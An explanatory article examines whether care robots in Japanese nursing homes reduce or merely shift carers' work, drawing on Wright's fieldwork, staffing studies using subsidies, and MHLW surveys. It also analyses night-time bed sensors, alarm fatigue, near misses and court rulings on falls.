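Catherine Thorbecke points out in a column carried by Taipei Times (2026) that Wright's fieldwork predates the current generation of AI. But in one of the Tokyo nursing homes she visited that April, she saw staff restart a Pepper that had been slumped in a corner. It led an exercise class while a human handler beside it made the same movements. A language model might help a newer robot answer residents who ask what it is, which would spare staff one of their daily tasks, but the robot would still be too short for the back row to see.

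### The work that came with the machines

Wright listed these tasks in an article for MIT Technology Review, which Asian Robotics Review quotes. Staff had to move, maintain, clean, start up and operate the robots, explain them to residents again and again, supervise residents who were using them, and put them away afterwards. Some engineers who developed care robots did not regard this as work, and a study that times only the lift or the exercise class would miss most of it.

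Wright's carers were already running along corridors to answer nurse calls, and he says that even a few minutes an hour spent on the robots affected how they dealt with residents. Three minutes an hour would come to 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Carers mostly made up the time by talking less with residents, because a chat is easier to postpone than helping someone to the toilet.

Before going to Sakura, Wright spent three months at AIST, the national research institute that ran the government's main care robot project. His observations there help explain why the developers had not foreseen this extra work. AIST's engineers helped companies manage their projects and test their products for safety, but did not build the robots themselves. Wright calls their thinking "algorithmic care". They divided care into separate physical actions and pieces of speech, such as moving someone from A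 to B or feeding them, and asked which of these a machine could perform. This approach left out the carer's reasons for doing each thing and the relationship that made it easier.

The engineers had few chances to correct it. During his three months, Wright knew of only one time they visited a care home and met the people meant to use the devices. Not all of them believed that robots would solve the problem, and one told him, "I don't know whether robots are a practical solution." Hundt cites interviews with other Japanese roboticists who had wanted to work with older people but whose organisations would not give them the resources. Budgets and priorities therefore contributed as much as the engineers' attitudes to the gap between the laboratory and the care home.

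The state's priorities included building a robot export industry, which Marshall wishes Wright had said more about. The national government had spent over $300 million by 2018, when the world market for nursing and care robots was worth $48 million and Japan's share was $19 million. An official who wanted exports might have seen an impressive humanoid as a better investment than a hoist that fitted through the doors at Sakura.

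Sakura was one home with one manager, and six weeks is little time for shift workers to learn to use a robot. But Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several homes that had bought robots, and people from the companies that made them. He found substantial evidence that the homes had largely stopped using the robots within a few months. Carers in Denmark similarly rejected Telenoid, a remote-controlled Japanese robot, because it took extra time to use.

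The health ministry's 2025 survey found a milder problem, with about four in five owners of transfer aids and of companion robots still using them. That share may be too high, because homes with a robot in storage had little reason to reply. Wright's interviews came from a handful of homes and companies. His findings apply best to transfer aids and companion robots, the two types that owners in the survey most often gave up. He did not try out a monitoring device, which staff don't have to fetch, explain or put away.

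### Would robots make care work cheaper?

Wright argues from what he saw at Sakura that care robots displace labour without replacing it. The home needed as many carers with the robots as without them, but the carers did less talking and touching and more pushing, starting and storing of machines. Wright says this increased the distance between carers and residents, whereas the carers themselves talked about the need to be close.

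Wright then asks what would happen if homes adopted such robots on a large scale. Long-term care insurance has limited funds, so a home that spends more on machines has less for wages unless the government contributes more. The machines would also leave carers with simpler tasks, which employers could use as a reason to hire less-trained people and pay them less. He thinks homes would probably also have to become larger, to spread the cost of the robots over more residents.

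Many of the cheaper workers might come from abroad. Politicians had promoted robots partly as a way to avoid immigration, but Wright thinks the two could go together. Carers told him that foreigners would struggle in a Japanese home because they didn't know the traditional songs, which were an important part of life at Sakura. With Pepper at the front of the room, a carer wouldn't need to know the songs or speak much Japanese, and would only have to copy the robot's arm movements. Wright fears that migrants in such jobs would be easy to exploit.

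Wright presents this prediction as a hypothesis. He saw tasks become simpler during short trials, but the trials ended before he could have seen wages fall or a home replace trained staff with untrained ones. Studies that compare many homes may provide evidence against the prediction. Thorbecke mentions 2025 research that found Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots lost fewer workers, and suggested that robots can free staff for tasks that need a human touch.

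The idea that care homes use robots and migrant workers together has better support. Vogt and König report that many care facilities in Japan respond to the labour shortage in more than one way, and that these responses often supplement each other. But they cite Wright's article among their sources for this, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. Using both also doesn't mean that carers are badly paid. A tablet that helps a foreign carer read residents' notes could make the carer better at the job.

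Sakura's carers were not hostile to technology in general. They kept their records on iPads, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which took over the hoovering and mopping that the carers had never wanted to do. The vacuum cleaners also needed emptying and putting away, but a clean floor was almost all that anyone wanted from them, and the carers had not relied on mopping to find out how residents were feeling.

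## Do robots reduce staff work or move it?

Sakura borrowed each robot for only six weeks, so Wright couldn't see how a home changes its staffing once it owns robots. The economists Karen Eggleston (Stanford University), Toshiaki Iizuka (University of Tokyo) and Yong Suk Lee (University of Notre Dame) have studied this using surveys of hundreds of Japanese nursing homes. In both of their main studies, homes with robots had more staff than similar homes without them. But more staff doesn't necessarily mean more hours of care or less work for each carer.

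### Subsidies as a natural experiment

The first study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), uses survey responses from 857 nursing homes, collected by the Care Work Foundation in 2017. Some kind of robot was in use in 26 per cent of the homes. Monitoring devices were the most common, in 15 per cent of homes, and 8 per cent had a transfer aid.

Homes with robots employed an average of 48 care workers, compared with 40 in homes without them. But the homes with robots had slightly frailer residents and were more likely to have a personnel manager. Adjusting for such differences shrank the gap to about 4 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Even a larger gap wouldn't have shown that robots caused it, because a well-run home may both buy robots and attract staff. Some homes may also buy robots because they can't find staff, which would hide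 any benefit.

The best test would be to assign robots to nursing homes at random. Eggleston and her colleagues used prefectural subsidies as a substitute for random assignment, which economists call an instrumental variable. From 2015, some prefectures paid part of the price of a care robot, typically half, up to 100,000 yen. Each prefecture planned how many robots it would subsidise in a year, and by 2017 the plans ranged from none to more than one per nursing home. A home in a prefecture that planned many subsidies was therefore more likely to get a robot than an identical home in a prefecture with no scheme. If the plans had no other connection with staffing, any difference in staffing between prefectures with larger and smaller plans must have come from the robots.

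One extra planned robot per home raised the share of homes with robots by about 43 percentage points. The study's results imply that it was also associated with about 12 per cent more care workers. Since only about 43 in every 100 homes had adopted robots as a result of the extra planned robot, the researchers in effect divided 12 by 0.43 to estimate a 28 per cent increase in care workers for a home that adopted robots.

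The table shows two sets of estimates, one from the ordinary adjusted comparison and one based on subsidies. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty due to chance. If an estimate is less than about twice its standard error, the true value could plausibly be zero.

| Outcome in homes with robots | Adjusted comparison | Estimate using subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +4% (3) | +28% (7) |
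| All nurses | +7% (3) | +39% (13) |
| Total staff | +6% (4) | +26% (11) |
| Care workers on regular contracts | +3% (4) | −8% (12) |
| Care workers on non-regular contracts | +8% (6) | +106% (17) |
| Manager calls retention a problem | −2 points (4) | −26 points (12) |

Regular employees have permanent, usually full-time contracts, while non-regular employees have temporary or part-time contracts with fewer benefits. All of the estimated growth in staff was among non-regular employees. The study's percentages for staff numbers come directly from its logarithmic results, a method that is accurate for small changes but understates large increases. The result for non-regular care workers implies that their number almost tripled. The average home had about 12, so adopting robots would have meant finding more than 20 extra people in a sector with a severe shortage of workers.

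### What would break the comparison

An increase that large is a reason to examine the subsidies closely. The method fails if prefectures with generous subsidies differed from the others in some way that affected staffing directly. The robot subsidies came from a larger fund that also paid for recruiting care workers and improving buildings, and a prefecture that was active in one of these areas may have been active in all three. The researchers adjusted for the other two kinds of spending, as well as for income, unemployment, the number of older people and local managers' views on how hard it was to hire.

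The way prefectures planned their subsidies is a more serious problem. Municipalities asked nursing homes whether they intended to adopt robots, then passed the totals to the prefecture. The planned number of subsidies therefore partly reflects how keen local homes already were to adopt robots. If ambitious managers wanted robots and were also expanding their staff, the method would count the expansion as an effect of the robots.

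Eggleston and colleagues compared prefectures with and without subsidies and found no clear differences in their populations or labour markets. This is only mildly reassuring, because Japan has only 47 prefectures and the main test used 20 characteristics at once, so it could have missed quite large differences. Such a test also cannot detect unmeasured differences, such as how ambitious managers are.

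The estimate for all care workers also depends on what the researchers adjust for. When they adjusted for prefecture and type of home, but not for residents, robots made no clear difference to the number of care workers. The 28 per cent increase appeared only after they adjusted for the number of residents at each care grade in each home, which is reasonable because a home with more or frailer residents needs more staff. The shift in contracts is the safer finding, because the estimate was higher for non-regular care workers than for regular ones with every set of adjustments.

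Results for individual types of robot are much less believable. The same method applied to transfer aids alone implies that adopting them multiplies the number of non-regular care workers in a home by about nineteen. The method uses only one measure of subsidies, so it can't separate the effect of transfer aids from the effect of sensors, which the same scheme also helped homes buy.

An earlier analysis by the team, also based on robot subsidies, reached a different conclusion. Its abstract, posted by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that robots had little causal effect on overall staffing or wages and increased turnover among regular care workers. The current version finds no clear effect on turnover. Both versions report a shift towards non-regular staff, though the abstract mentions this only for nurses.

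*Shorenstein APARC's Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, Stanford's news article about the study, says the researchers could "confidently isolate" the effects of the technology. The study itself is more cautious and calls for further work on cause and effect. Its evidence makes it unlikely that the robots of 2017 caused large job losses, but doesn't show that adopting a robot increases a home's staff by a quarter.

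### More people on the rota

The survey asked how many people a home employed but not how many hours they worked. A manager who replaces one full-time carer with two half-time carers adds an employee without adding any hours of care. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may be zero.

The homes' finances suggest that total hours rose by much less than a quarter. Prices are fixed and nursing homes are nearly full, so a home can't easily earn more to pay for extra staff. In the study, revenue grew no faster in homes that adopted robots, and the earlier Stanford abstract found that wages took a smaller share of revenue after adoption. The new employees were therefore probably working short hours, or doing hours that regular staff had worked before.

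Sensors could make it easier to rely on part-time carers. A regular carer might know from experience which residents tend to get up after lunch, but a part-timer who doesn't know them well can respond to an alert on a handset. Short shifts suit some workers, and the Japan Nursing Association has encouraged part-time work to reduce stress. But non-regular care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 63 yen above the average minimum wage, and had less job security.

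Robots also seemed to help homes keep staff. About a third of all managers said retention was a problem, and the subsidy estimate suggests robots reduced this share by 26 percentage points, though the plausible range runs from about 2 points to about 50. The estimates also show a slight fall in actual departures, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. Managers may have worried less about retention because they had more part-timers to call on, even if people were leaving at much the same rate.

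Robots may have reduced nurses' pay. The first version of the study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), reported in its abstract that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses. The 2026 version gives the estimated reduction in an appendix as about 24 per cent, or roughly 80,000 yen a month for a nurse on the average wage. Care workers' pay showed no clear change.

The researchers suspect that nurses earned less because monitoring devices let them work fewer night hours. If so, a tired nurse might welcome the change, while one who relied on the income from nights might not. Without data on hours, nobody can tell whether the nurses worked less or were paid less for the same work.

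### More sensors, slightly more staff

The second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), surveyed nursing homes in early 2020 and the same homes again in 2022 about which robots they had and how much of each task the robots did. *Labour Economics* published it in its January 2025 volume. Thorbecke's column cited this study as evidence that robots help homes keep workers.

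According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, a 10 per cent increase in robots was associated with 0.24 per cent more staff. The relationship was stronger for monitoring devices. Homes had an average of 7.7 of them in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with 3 per cent more care staff, or about 1.2 people. These figures are far below the first study's 26 to 39 per cent, but they measure something slightly different, since adding to a stock of robots is a smaller step than buying the first one. They are close to the result of the first study's ordinary adjusted comparison, and only its subsidy method produced the very large effects.

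The second study's results are associations, as Eggleston and colleagues say. It adjusts for Covid and for each home's size, management and location, but it doesn't use subsidies as a natural experiment. Covid is particularly hard to adjust for because, between the two surveys, it changed who was willing to work in a nursing home and how staff spent their time. A home that coped well with the pandemic might have kept its carers, looked after its residents better and had enough money left for sensors.

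Again, the growth was mainly in non-regular staff. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a summary by another US think tank, reports that the number of full-time care workers fell by 3 per cent while overall employment of carers and nurses grew. Both studies therefore suggest that homes with robots employ more people, but fewer of them full-time.

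Unlike the first study, the second also includes information about residents. ITIF gives a 26 per cent reduction in pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when someone lies in one position for too long, and a 7 per cent reduction in falls at night. Staff also made less use of belts, rails and other restraints that stop residents from getting up. The reductions in ulcers and restraint use were clearest for monitoring devices.

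Sensors could plausibly have produced these improvements. A record showing that a resident hasn't moved for three hours can prompt a carer to turn them, which helps prevent pressure ulcers. If an alert sounds when someone leaves the bed, staff may also feel less need to keep that person in it. Both benefits depend on a carer being free to respond, so the sensors and the extra 3 per cent of staff may have contributed together.

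### More walking and more falls

Homes with more mobility robots had more falls, according to the Cato Institute summary, which doesn't give the size of the increase. The summary suggests that problems can arise when frail residents use new technology to move about more.

This finding covers more than walking aids, though it is often taken to be about them. The first study, which sorts robots in the same way, counted devices for walking, using the toilet and bathing as "mobility robots", and bathing aids were the most common of these in 2017. Some of the extra falls may therefore have happened in wet bathrooms and had nothing to do with walking.

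If walking aids were responsible, the result shows a conflict between two things people want from care, which are to keep an older person moving and to keep her safe. Muscles weaken without use, and most people would rather walk to lunch than be pushed. But a resident who sits in a wheelchair all day has few chances to fall, and any device that gets her out of it increases them.

A walking aid could make each hour of walking safer and still increase falls, because people who use it may walk more. Suppose a woman walks for 10 minutes a day and falls once in every 100 hours of walking. She walks about 61 hours a year and can expect 0.6 falls. With the aid, she falls once in every 150 hours but walks for 30 minutes a day, or about 183 hours a year, and can expect 1.2 falls. A manager who counts falls per resident would conclude that the aid had doubled the danger, while a physiotherapist who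 counts falls per hour of walking would recommend it.

The two numbers aren't enough to decide whether she should use the aid. A fall may only bruise her, or it may break her hip, after which she might never walk again. She may think the walk to lunch is worth the risk, or she may be terrified of falling. The walking aid can't weigh these things, so somebody in the home has to, and the answer will differ between two residents with the same care grade.

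The restraint figures involve the same trade-off. Homes usually restrain people to prevent falls, so a home that stops accepts some risk in exchange for freedom of movement. A manager whose only target was fewer falls could meet it by removing the walking aids and bringing back the belts.

Several other explanations also fit the data. Homes may have bought mobility robots because their residents were already falling, or because the homes specialised in rehabilitation and took people who were learning to walk again. Carers may have trusted the robots too much and stood too far away. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how long residents walked, whether they were using a robot when they fell and how badly they were hurt.

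### What timing the work has shown

Staff numbers are a poor measure of whether a robot makes an individual carer's day easier. Finding out requires a time-and-motion study, in which observers record what carers do through a shift and how long each task takes. *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* studied HAL and another wearable transfer aid in two Japanese nursing homes that had used the devices daily for more than two years. Observers recorded two or three daytime shifts in each home, avoiding days with special events. This design suits the study of skilled use, but it leaves out the months when staff are learning and the homes that stopped using the devices.

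Eggleston and colleagues describe a broader government pilot in 40 nursing homes. Managers reported that with monitoring devices one worker could provide help that had previously taken several, but the time required did not decrease. Carers said that free-standing transfer aids took time to use, but they also reported better communication and greater safety. Transfer aids helped protect carers from pain but did not change residents' satisfaction.

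These results suggest that a device can reduce strain, or the number of people a task needs, without making the task quicker. That alone may justify buying a transfer aid. In a government survey, 14 per cent of people who had left care work gave back pain as a reason. But a manager who bought the aid expecting shorter shifts would be disappointed.

Managers and carers may also see the benefits differently. In January 2020 Eggleston's team surveyed more than 700 nursing-home managers, and 72 per cent agreed that monitoring devices relieve workers' mental stress. In a separate government survey, 42 per cent of workers who had used the devices said these reduced the psychological burden. The questions differed, so the gap is only suggestive. Managers may have been too optimistic, perhaps because they don't answer the alerts.

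Research outside Japan has been no more conclusive. A 2024 systematic review by Trainum and colleagues examined nursing staff's views of care robots. As Eggleston and colleagues report, staff broadly agreed that robots should act as assistants and reduce their workload, but few studies had found that the robots did this consistently. Staff were happier for robots to take on heavy or indirect tasks than to bathe, feed or comfort people. Because the review covers staff's views, it is better evidence of what carers would accept than of how much time robots save.

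Other reviews have found much of the same extra work that Wright saw at Sakura, along with technical faults that staff have to deal with. This work can affect patients too. *Retaining Healthcare Workers*, a systematic review, describes a study by Huang and colleagues in which nurses who spent more effort keeping robots running also reported more time pressure. The association was weak, but it suggests why a robot that works well in a demonstration may not help on a busy ward. Another study in the review found that nurses who felt robots let them concentrate on their main work were more satisfied with their jobs.

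### One shift, in minutes

A robot can save time overall and still make one carer's day harder. In the following example, two carers work an eight-hour day shift and use a free-standing transfer aid for six trips to the toilet. The saving of nine minutes a trip is the health ministry's figure for a transfer aid, and every other number is invented.

| Task | Minutes in the shift | Who gains or loses the time |
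|---|---|---|
| Moving and lifting saved, 6 × 9 | 54 saved | Second carer, who no longer has to help |
| Fetching and returning the aid, 6 × 3 | 18 added | First carer |
| Explaining the aid and reassuring the resident, 6 × 2 | 12 added | First carer |
| Cleaning, charging and checking the aid | 10 added | First carer |
| Showing a new part-timer how to use it | 8 added | Second carer |
| **Net result for both carers** | **6 saved** | First carer loses 40, second gains 46 |

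A study that timed only the lifting would find a saving of 54 minutes, but over the whole shift the saving would be 6 minutes. It would disappear if fetching and returning the machine took four minutes each time instead of three. If the home kept the machine beside the toilet, the saving would be 24 minutes. Where a home can store a machine may therefore matter more than how fast it lifts.

The total also doesn't show who does the extra work. The first carer has 40 minutes less for other work and may well decide that the robot is a nuisance. The second carer has 46 minutes more. The manager can use that time for conversation with residents, have the second carer help the first, or cut the second carer's hours. Residents get more attention under only some of these choices, even though the robot works the same way under all of them.

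The table leaves out residents' time. Each resident has to wait while the carer fetches the machine, and two minutes is a long time for somebody who urgently needs the toilet. If the wait leads to an accident, a carer will have to wash and change the resident, which will use up the six minutes.

### Why Wright saw something different

Wright found that robots added to the carers' work, while the two surveys found more staff and fewer complaints about retention where robots were used. Both findings can be right because they mostly concern different machines. Monitoring devices were the most common robots in the surveys and showed the clearest benefits, but Wright did not test one.

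The surveys also count homes that returned their robots, such as Sakura, as homes without robots. This makes the average experience of owners look better than that of all homes that have tried one.

Homes that adopt robots tend to have more active managers. In 2017, 59 per cent of adopters were trying to raise wages to keep staff, compared with 45 per cent of other homes. These managers may also be more likely to train staff properly and assign someone to charge the robots. Many homes lack basic support for staff. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* cites a survey on care equipment and staff education in which 63 per cent of 311 Japanese care facilities lacked sufficient manuals.

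With time and practice, a transfer aid may bring carers and residents closer, the opposite of what Sakura's carers feared. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a case study in one nursing home, follows earlier research in which the same team found that carers spoke to residents more often after long-term use of transfer equipment, and that both smiled more. Carers who no longer have to think about the controls or their backs may have more attention for the person they are lifting. The team also noted reports that about half of the facilities with robotic equipment did not seem to be using it effectively, so this outcome isn't guaranteed.

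The surveys partly support Wright's prediction that robots would lead homes to hire lower-paid workers in less secure jobs. Both found growth mainly in non-regular jobs. But the first found no clear fall in care workers' pay, and neither shows that homes replaced trained carers with untrained ones.

Wright also expected robots and migrant workers to arrive together. In 2017, 21 per cent of homes with robots employed foreign workers, compared with 14 per cent of homes without them. Eggleston and colleagues used the subsidies to test whether robots had caused this difference, and estimated an effect close to zero. But the margin of error was about 26 percentage points in either direction, so robots could still have had a substantial effect on whether homes employed foreign workers.

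## What happens when a sensor replaces a night round?

Monitoring devices, which had the best record in those surveys, are often used at night, when a few carers look after a whole building of residents behind closed doors. On a traditional night round, a carer goes from room to room at fixed times, looks at each resident, and turns or changes those who need it. A carer with a sensor system can do something else until a handset rings, and often goes into a room because of a reading from the bed rather than at a scheduled time.

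### From a movement to a visit

The simplest device is a mat beside the bed that sends a signal when someone steps on it. Some sensors lie under the mattress and detect heartbeat, breathing and movement. Others track the body with infrared light or a camera. In MHLW's 2025 survey, 86.1 per cent of the homes using monitoring devices had sensors and 31.9 per cent had cameras, so some had both.

Staff then choose a threshold, the point at which a reading sets off an alert. For a resident who tends to fall as soon as she stands, the alert has to come when she sits up, because a carer needs time to reach her. A resident who walks steadily to the toilet may not need an alert. MHLW's *介護保険施設等における事故予防及び事故発生時の対応に関するガイドライン* (2025), a guideline on preventing accidents, recommends matching alerts to each resident's condition and tells homes not to rely entirely on the devices.

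A carer may be washing another resident when the alert arrives. She can go at once, look at an image if the system provides one, or wait. The system keeps a record, which may be just a time or may include video. *ICT・IoT・AI 等活用事例集*, a collection of success stories from the business federation 関経連, describes a nursing home whose cameras send alerts to staff smartphones and save footage from before and after a fall. The home wanted to find out why residents fell and to show their families what had happened. It reported that unnecessary visits dropped to a fifth of the previous number, which is probably close to the best a home can expect.

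In MHLW's survey, 79.6 per cent of owners of these systems had wanted them to prevent accidents and near misses. But the software contains only a rule such as "send an alert when the weight leaves the mattress". This rule is a good proxy for safety if leaving the bed is the main danger and somebody can arrive in time. It produces no alert for a resident who has a fever or is lying awake in pain.

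The rule can also mislead staff when it works as the manufacturer intended. The Association for Technical Aids, a Japanese foundation that collects near misses with care equipment, describes a sensor that read heartbeat and breathing and showed one resident as "out of bed" during the night. A worker saw from the doorway that the resident was in bed, took the display for an error and did nothing. Some of these sensors show "out of bed" whenever they can't detect a heartbeat or breathing, so the resident may have been dead. The home used the device only to tell when people got up, and had no procedure for when vital signs disappeared.

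The foundation prepares such cases for training. MHLW's *福祉用具ヒヤリハット事例集2024* (2025), a printed collection, says its editors adapt them from reports by care providers, local governments and safety agencies. The cases show how something can go wrong, but not how often it does.

### How homes changed their rounds

Of the 2,705 homes using monitoring devices, 77.6 per cent still made regular rounds to residents who needed visits at night. Another 20.0 per cent made no regular rounds and visited residents only individually, for example when a sensor reacted. Among the homes with rounds, 71.8 per cent made them every two or three hours and 17.1 per cent about once an hour.

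Many homes had relaxed their schedule of rounds, though. When asked what they had changed, 40.4 per cent said they had moved from fixed rounds to visits based on residents' condition, 35.8 per cent said they made rounds less often, and 20.8 per cent said they had limited which residents or areas the rounds covered. Homes could choose more than one answer. A quarter had changed nothing.

Only 90 homes (3.3 per cent) had cut the number of night staff, although the government has relaxed some staffing rules for homes with sensors. So far, the devices have mostly changed what night staff do.

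One obstacle to replacing rounds is that many homes have too few devices. MHLW's summary shows that only 32.9 per cent of the 2,769 homes that owned monitoring devices could watch every resident individually, while 52.1 per cent could watch some of them. The rest didn't answer. A home with ten sensors and 40 residents has to decide whom to watch and still needs a way to check on the other 30.

Of the 677 homes that had not changed their rounds, 58.1 per cent said residents' condition didn't allow it, which was the most common reason. Another 24.4 per cent said staff felt uneasy about the idea.

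Staff have some reason to be uneasy, because many homes had done little to prepare for a night when the technology fails. Only 35.4 per cent of users checked their devices for faults on a regular schedule, and 12.5 per cent didn't check at all. Nearly two-thirds had kept the same emergency arrangements as before, such as which staff they could call in from nearby. More than half of all users saw problems with safety at night, but only about a third of those had done anything about them.

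### False alerts, missed alerts and workarounds

A sensor can send a carer to someone who needs nothing, or fail to alert them when someone needs help. In MHLW's survey, 32.3 per cent of users doubted the accuracy of their devices, 20.5 per cent said that responding to alerts had increased the number of visits, and 13.4 per cent said the extra information made it harder to tell whom to see first. But 66.0 per cent agreed that the devices had helped staff set priorities, for example when two calls came at once. The survey didn't measure how often alerts were wrong.

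When most alerts need no action, people respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. In one of the foundation's cases, visitors kept setting off the sensor in a resident's room, and staff assumed the alert was false and left it running. This was a reasonable assumption, but they didn't know that leaving the alert running would block a second one. Their receiver couldn't register another alert until somebody cleared the first, so they were late to learn that another resident had got out of bed.

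A more ordinary workaround is to turn the sensor off while washing or moving a resident, because it would otherwise ring the whole time. The carer then has to remember to turn it back on. The Japan Council for Quality Health Care, in its safety notice *離床センサーの電源入れ忘れ* (2023), counted 26 reports from January 2020 to February 2023 in which hospital staff forgot to turn the sensor back on and it missed a patient leaving the bed. Some of the patients fell. The count includes only cases that hospitals reported, so the true number is probably higher.

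Sensors in care settings have also been left disconnected or out of place. In another near-miss case, staff were slow to notice a resident wandering because the link between the mat and the nurse call was off. The foundation says some users had forgotten to connect the sensor when a new resident arrived. In a different case, someone had moved a floor mat and not put it back, and a resident who couldn't use a call button nearly fell while getting out of bed alone.

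A quiet handset can mean that everyone is asleep or that a sensor is off. When a carer misses a round, the record sheet has a gap that a colleague may notice. A disconnected mat leaves no such sign unless the system checks its connections and displays the result. A sensor that switched itself back on after ten minutes would prevent many of the hospital cases without anyone having to remember to turn it on.

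Human error is prominent in these cases partly because of how the foundation selects them. Its database in principle excludes accidents caused by the product itself, so it can't show whether faulty sensors or forgetful staff are the bigger problem. There were also few cases to choose from at first. The Mitsubishi Research Institute gathered near misses from homes that were already making active use of care robots, and noted in *介護ロボットの安全・安心な利用のための手引き* (2021) that it still had few examples.

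Another way to reduce alerts is to monitor fewer people. In MHLW's survey, 42.7 per cent of users limited which residents they monitored, though they reported doing so to protect privacy.

### Forty beds and 120 alerts

An example with invented numbers shows why staff are tempted to raise the threshold. Suppose a home has 40 beds, each with a sensor that sends three alerts a night, for a total of 120. One alert in twenty, or six a night, comes from someone who needs help. If a carer answers every alert and each visit takes three minutes, that adds up to six hours of staff time, all but 18 minutes of it spent on residents who needed nothing.

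Fixed rounds might have taken less time. A carer who spent one minute in each room every two hours would make 200 visits over a ten-hour night instead of 120. Each visit would be much shorter, so they would take 200 minutes in total, a little over half as long.

Suppose the home raises the threshold so that the sensor sends an alert only when a resident has left the bed, not when she sits up. This halves the alerts but misses one of the six real needs. The home could instead raise the threshold only for the 30 residents at lower risk. In the last row of the table, the ten residents at higher risk account for five of the six needs.

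| Threshold | Alerts a night | Staff time | Real needs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low for all 40 residents | 120 | 6 hours | None |
| High for all 40 residents | 60 | 3 hours | One a night |
| Low for ten at higher risk, high for the other 30 | 75 | 3 hours 45 minutes | One every six nights |

Raising the threshold for everyone saves three hours a night but misses 365 needs a year. If one in a hundred of those misses led to a broken hip, that would be three or four broken hips a year.

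But the low threshold is also dangerous, because it keeps carers busy. Suppose one of two carers is on a break. The other gets twelve alerts an hour and spends 36 minutes answering them. If alerts come at random, there is a 60 per cent chance that the next one will come while she is with another resident. With the high threshold, the chance is 30 per cent. It misses more needs, but the residents who do set off an alert usually get help sooner. To choose well, the home would have to know how much harm those waits do, and few homes are likely to have measured it.

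The mixed setting looks much better than either, provided staff can tell who is at higher risk. MHLW's guideline says accidents are particularly likely just after someone moves in, when staff don't yet know their habits, and suggests noting a new resident's movements for about a week. A cautious home would give every new resident a low threshold during that time.

An image on the handset can save more time than any of these changes. Spending ten seconds on the image for each of the 120 alerts would take 20 minutes. If this let carers rule out 90 of the false ones, they would make 30 visits, and the checks and visits together would take 110 minutes instead of six hours. Residents would lose some privacy, and carers would sometimes misread the image, as the worker in the doorway misread a resident who may have been dying.

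### What courts have expected of homes

In Japan, a care contract obliges the provider to protect residents' safety, as the lawyer Itō explains in *高齢者権利擁護に関する法的知識と労働問題* (2025), a training text for managers in Nagasaki Prefecture. A provider that breaches this duty may have to pay damages, but a fall is not automatically a breach. The test is whether staff could have foreseen and avoided the accident, according to *事故検討会通信 Vol.5* (2026), a newsletter from 全老健, the national association of geriatric health facilities.

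*在宅・介護施設等における事故報告に関連する事故の予防及び再発防止の研究* (Taneda, 2023), a government-funded study of care accidents, summarizes 55 court cases on falls. Only one summary mentions a bed-exit sensor. In that case, a nursing-home resident fell on the way to the toilet late at night and suffered bleeding around the brain. In February 2017 the Osaka District Court held that the home had breached its duty by not installing a sensor, and ordered it to pay damages.

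The ruling doesn't mean every bed needs a sensor. In May 2012 the Tokyo District Court rejected a claim over a short-stay resident who fell while trying to get out of bed early one morning. The court found nothing inadequate in the home's staffing or equipment for preventing falls.

None of the summaries concerns a sensor that was off, unplugged or unanswered, so we can only infer the likely outcome from the general test. A home that puts a sensor by someone's bed has more or less admitted that it foresaw a fall. If the sensor was off, the family could argue that switching it on would have prevented the fall. If it rang and nobody came, the home would have to explain what staff were doing, and the system's record would show how long the resident had waited.

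A care provider may be liable for a fall even if its staff were busy with another resident. In November 2022 the Kobe District Court ordered a hospital to pay about 5.32 million yen after an 87-year-old man with dementia fell in a corridor. A nurse had taken him to the toilet and then left to help another patient who had called. The court held that she could have foreseen that he was likely to fall.

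Ten medical and care organisations objected to this and a similar ruling in their joint statement, *介護・医療現場における転倒・転落* (2023). They argued that courts should judge staff by their actual working conditions, and that no amount of effort can reduce falls to zero. MHLW's guideline takes a similar view of falls in care homes, distinguishing accidents that a home can prevent from those it mostly can't. It also tells homes not to restrict residents' daily lives for the sake of safety.

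A case in the 全老健 newsletter shows how hard it can be to foresee a fall. Staff found a 94-year-old woman with dementia and fragile bones on the floor near her bed at about four in the morning. She had an operation for an injured hip and died the next day. She had fallen once before she moved in but not since, and in recent months she hadn't walked from her bed at that hour. But she had lost 4.1 kilograms in two and a half months, and the day before the accident she had been a little agitated after a family visit.

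In the 40-bed example, this woman might well have been one of the 30 residents with a high threshold, because her recent nights had been quiet. No bed sensor could have detected the visit. If somebody had told the night carer about it, she could have looked in at three o'clock or, if she had the authority to change the setting, lowered the threshold for one night.

Fear of lawsuits may also push homes towards lower alert thresholds. A missed fall can lead to a lawsuit, with a named victim and a time of injury. The harm from too many alerts, such as a hurried wash or a ten-minute wait for the toilet, is spread across all the residents and rarely leads to one. A manager who worries mainly about being sued will therefore tend to choose more alerts than the residents as a group would want.

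### What residents gain and give up

The most obvious gain is better sleep, because a carer who opens a door at two o'clock may wake a resident who was well. In MHLW's survey, 46.3 per cent of users agreed that residents slept better after the home changed its rounds, and 20.1 per cent disagreed. Some homes in MHLW's guideline also use sensors that record sleep to get people up when they are ready instead of all at once, which spreads out the work and has reduced falls at a busy time.

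A sensor can also bring help sooner. A carer who looks in for one minute every two hours sees less than 1 per cent of a resident's night. A resident who falls just after a round may lie on the floor for nearly two hours, whereas an alert could bring a carer within minutes. Homes with more monitoring devices used fewer restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers, though the devices may not have been the cause.

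The evidence on accidents is less clear. Among owners of monitoring devices, 73.9 per cent felt the devices had helped prevent accidents and near misses. But when MHLW asked 3,162 establishments that claimed the technology bonus what effects they had noticed, only 22.3 per cent said accidents and near misses had decreased, and 19.0 per cent said residents slept better. The groups and questions differed, so the answers don't directly contradict each other, but managers seem more willing to call a device useful than to report fewer accidents.

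Residents lose what the carer would have noticed in that one minute. She might hear a new cough, smell urine or find a blanket on the floor. She might also find a resident awake and frightened, and sit with her for a while. A mattress sensor may detect that the resident is restless, but not why. Staff could spend the time saved talking with residents during the day, but only 16.9 per cent of users agreed that the devices had led to more communication with residents.

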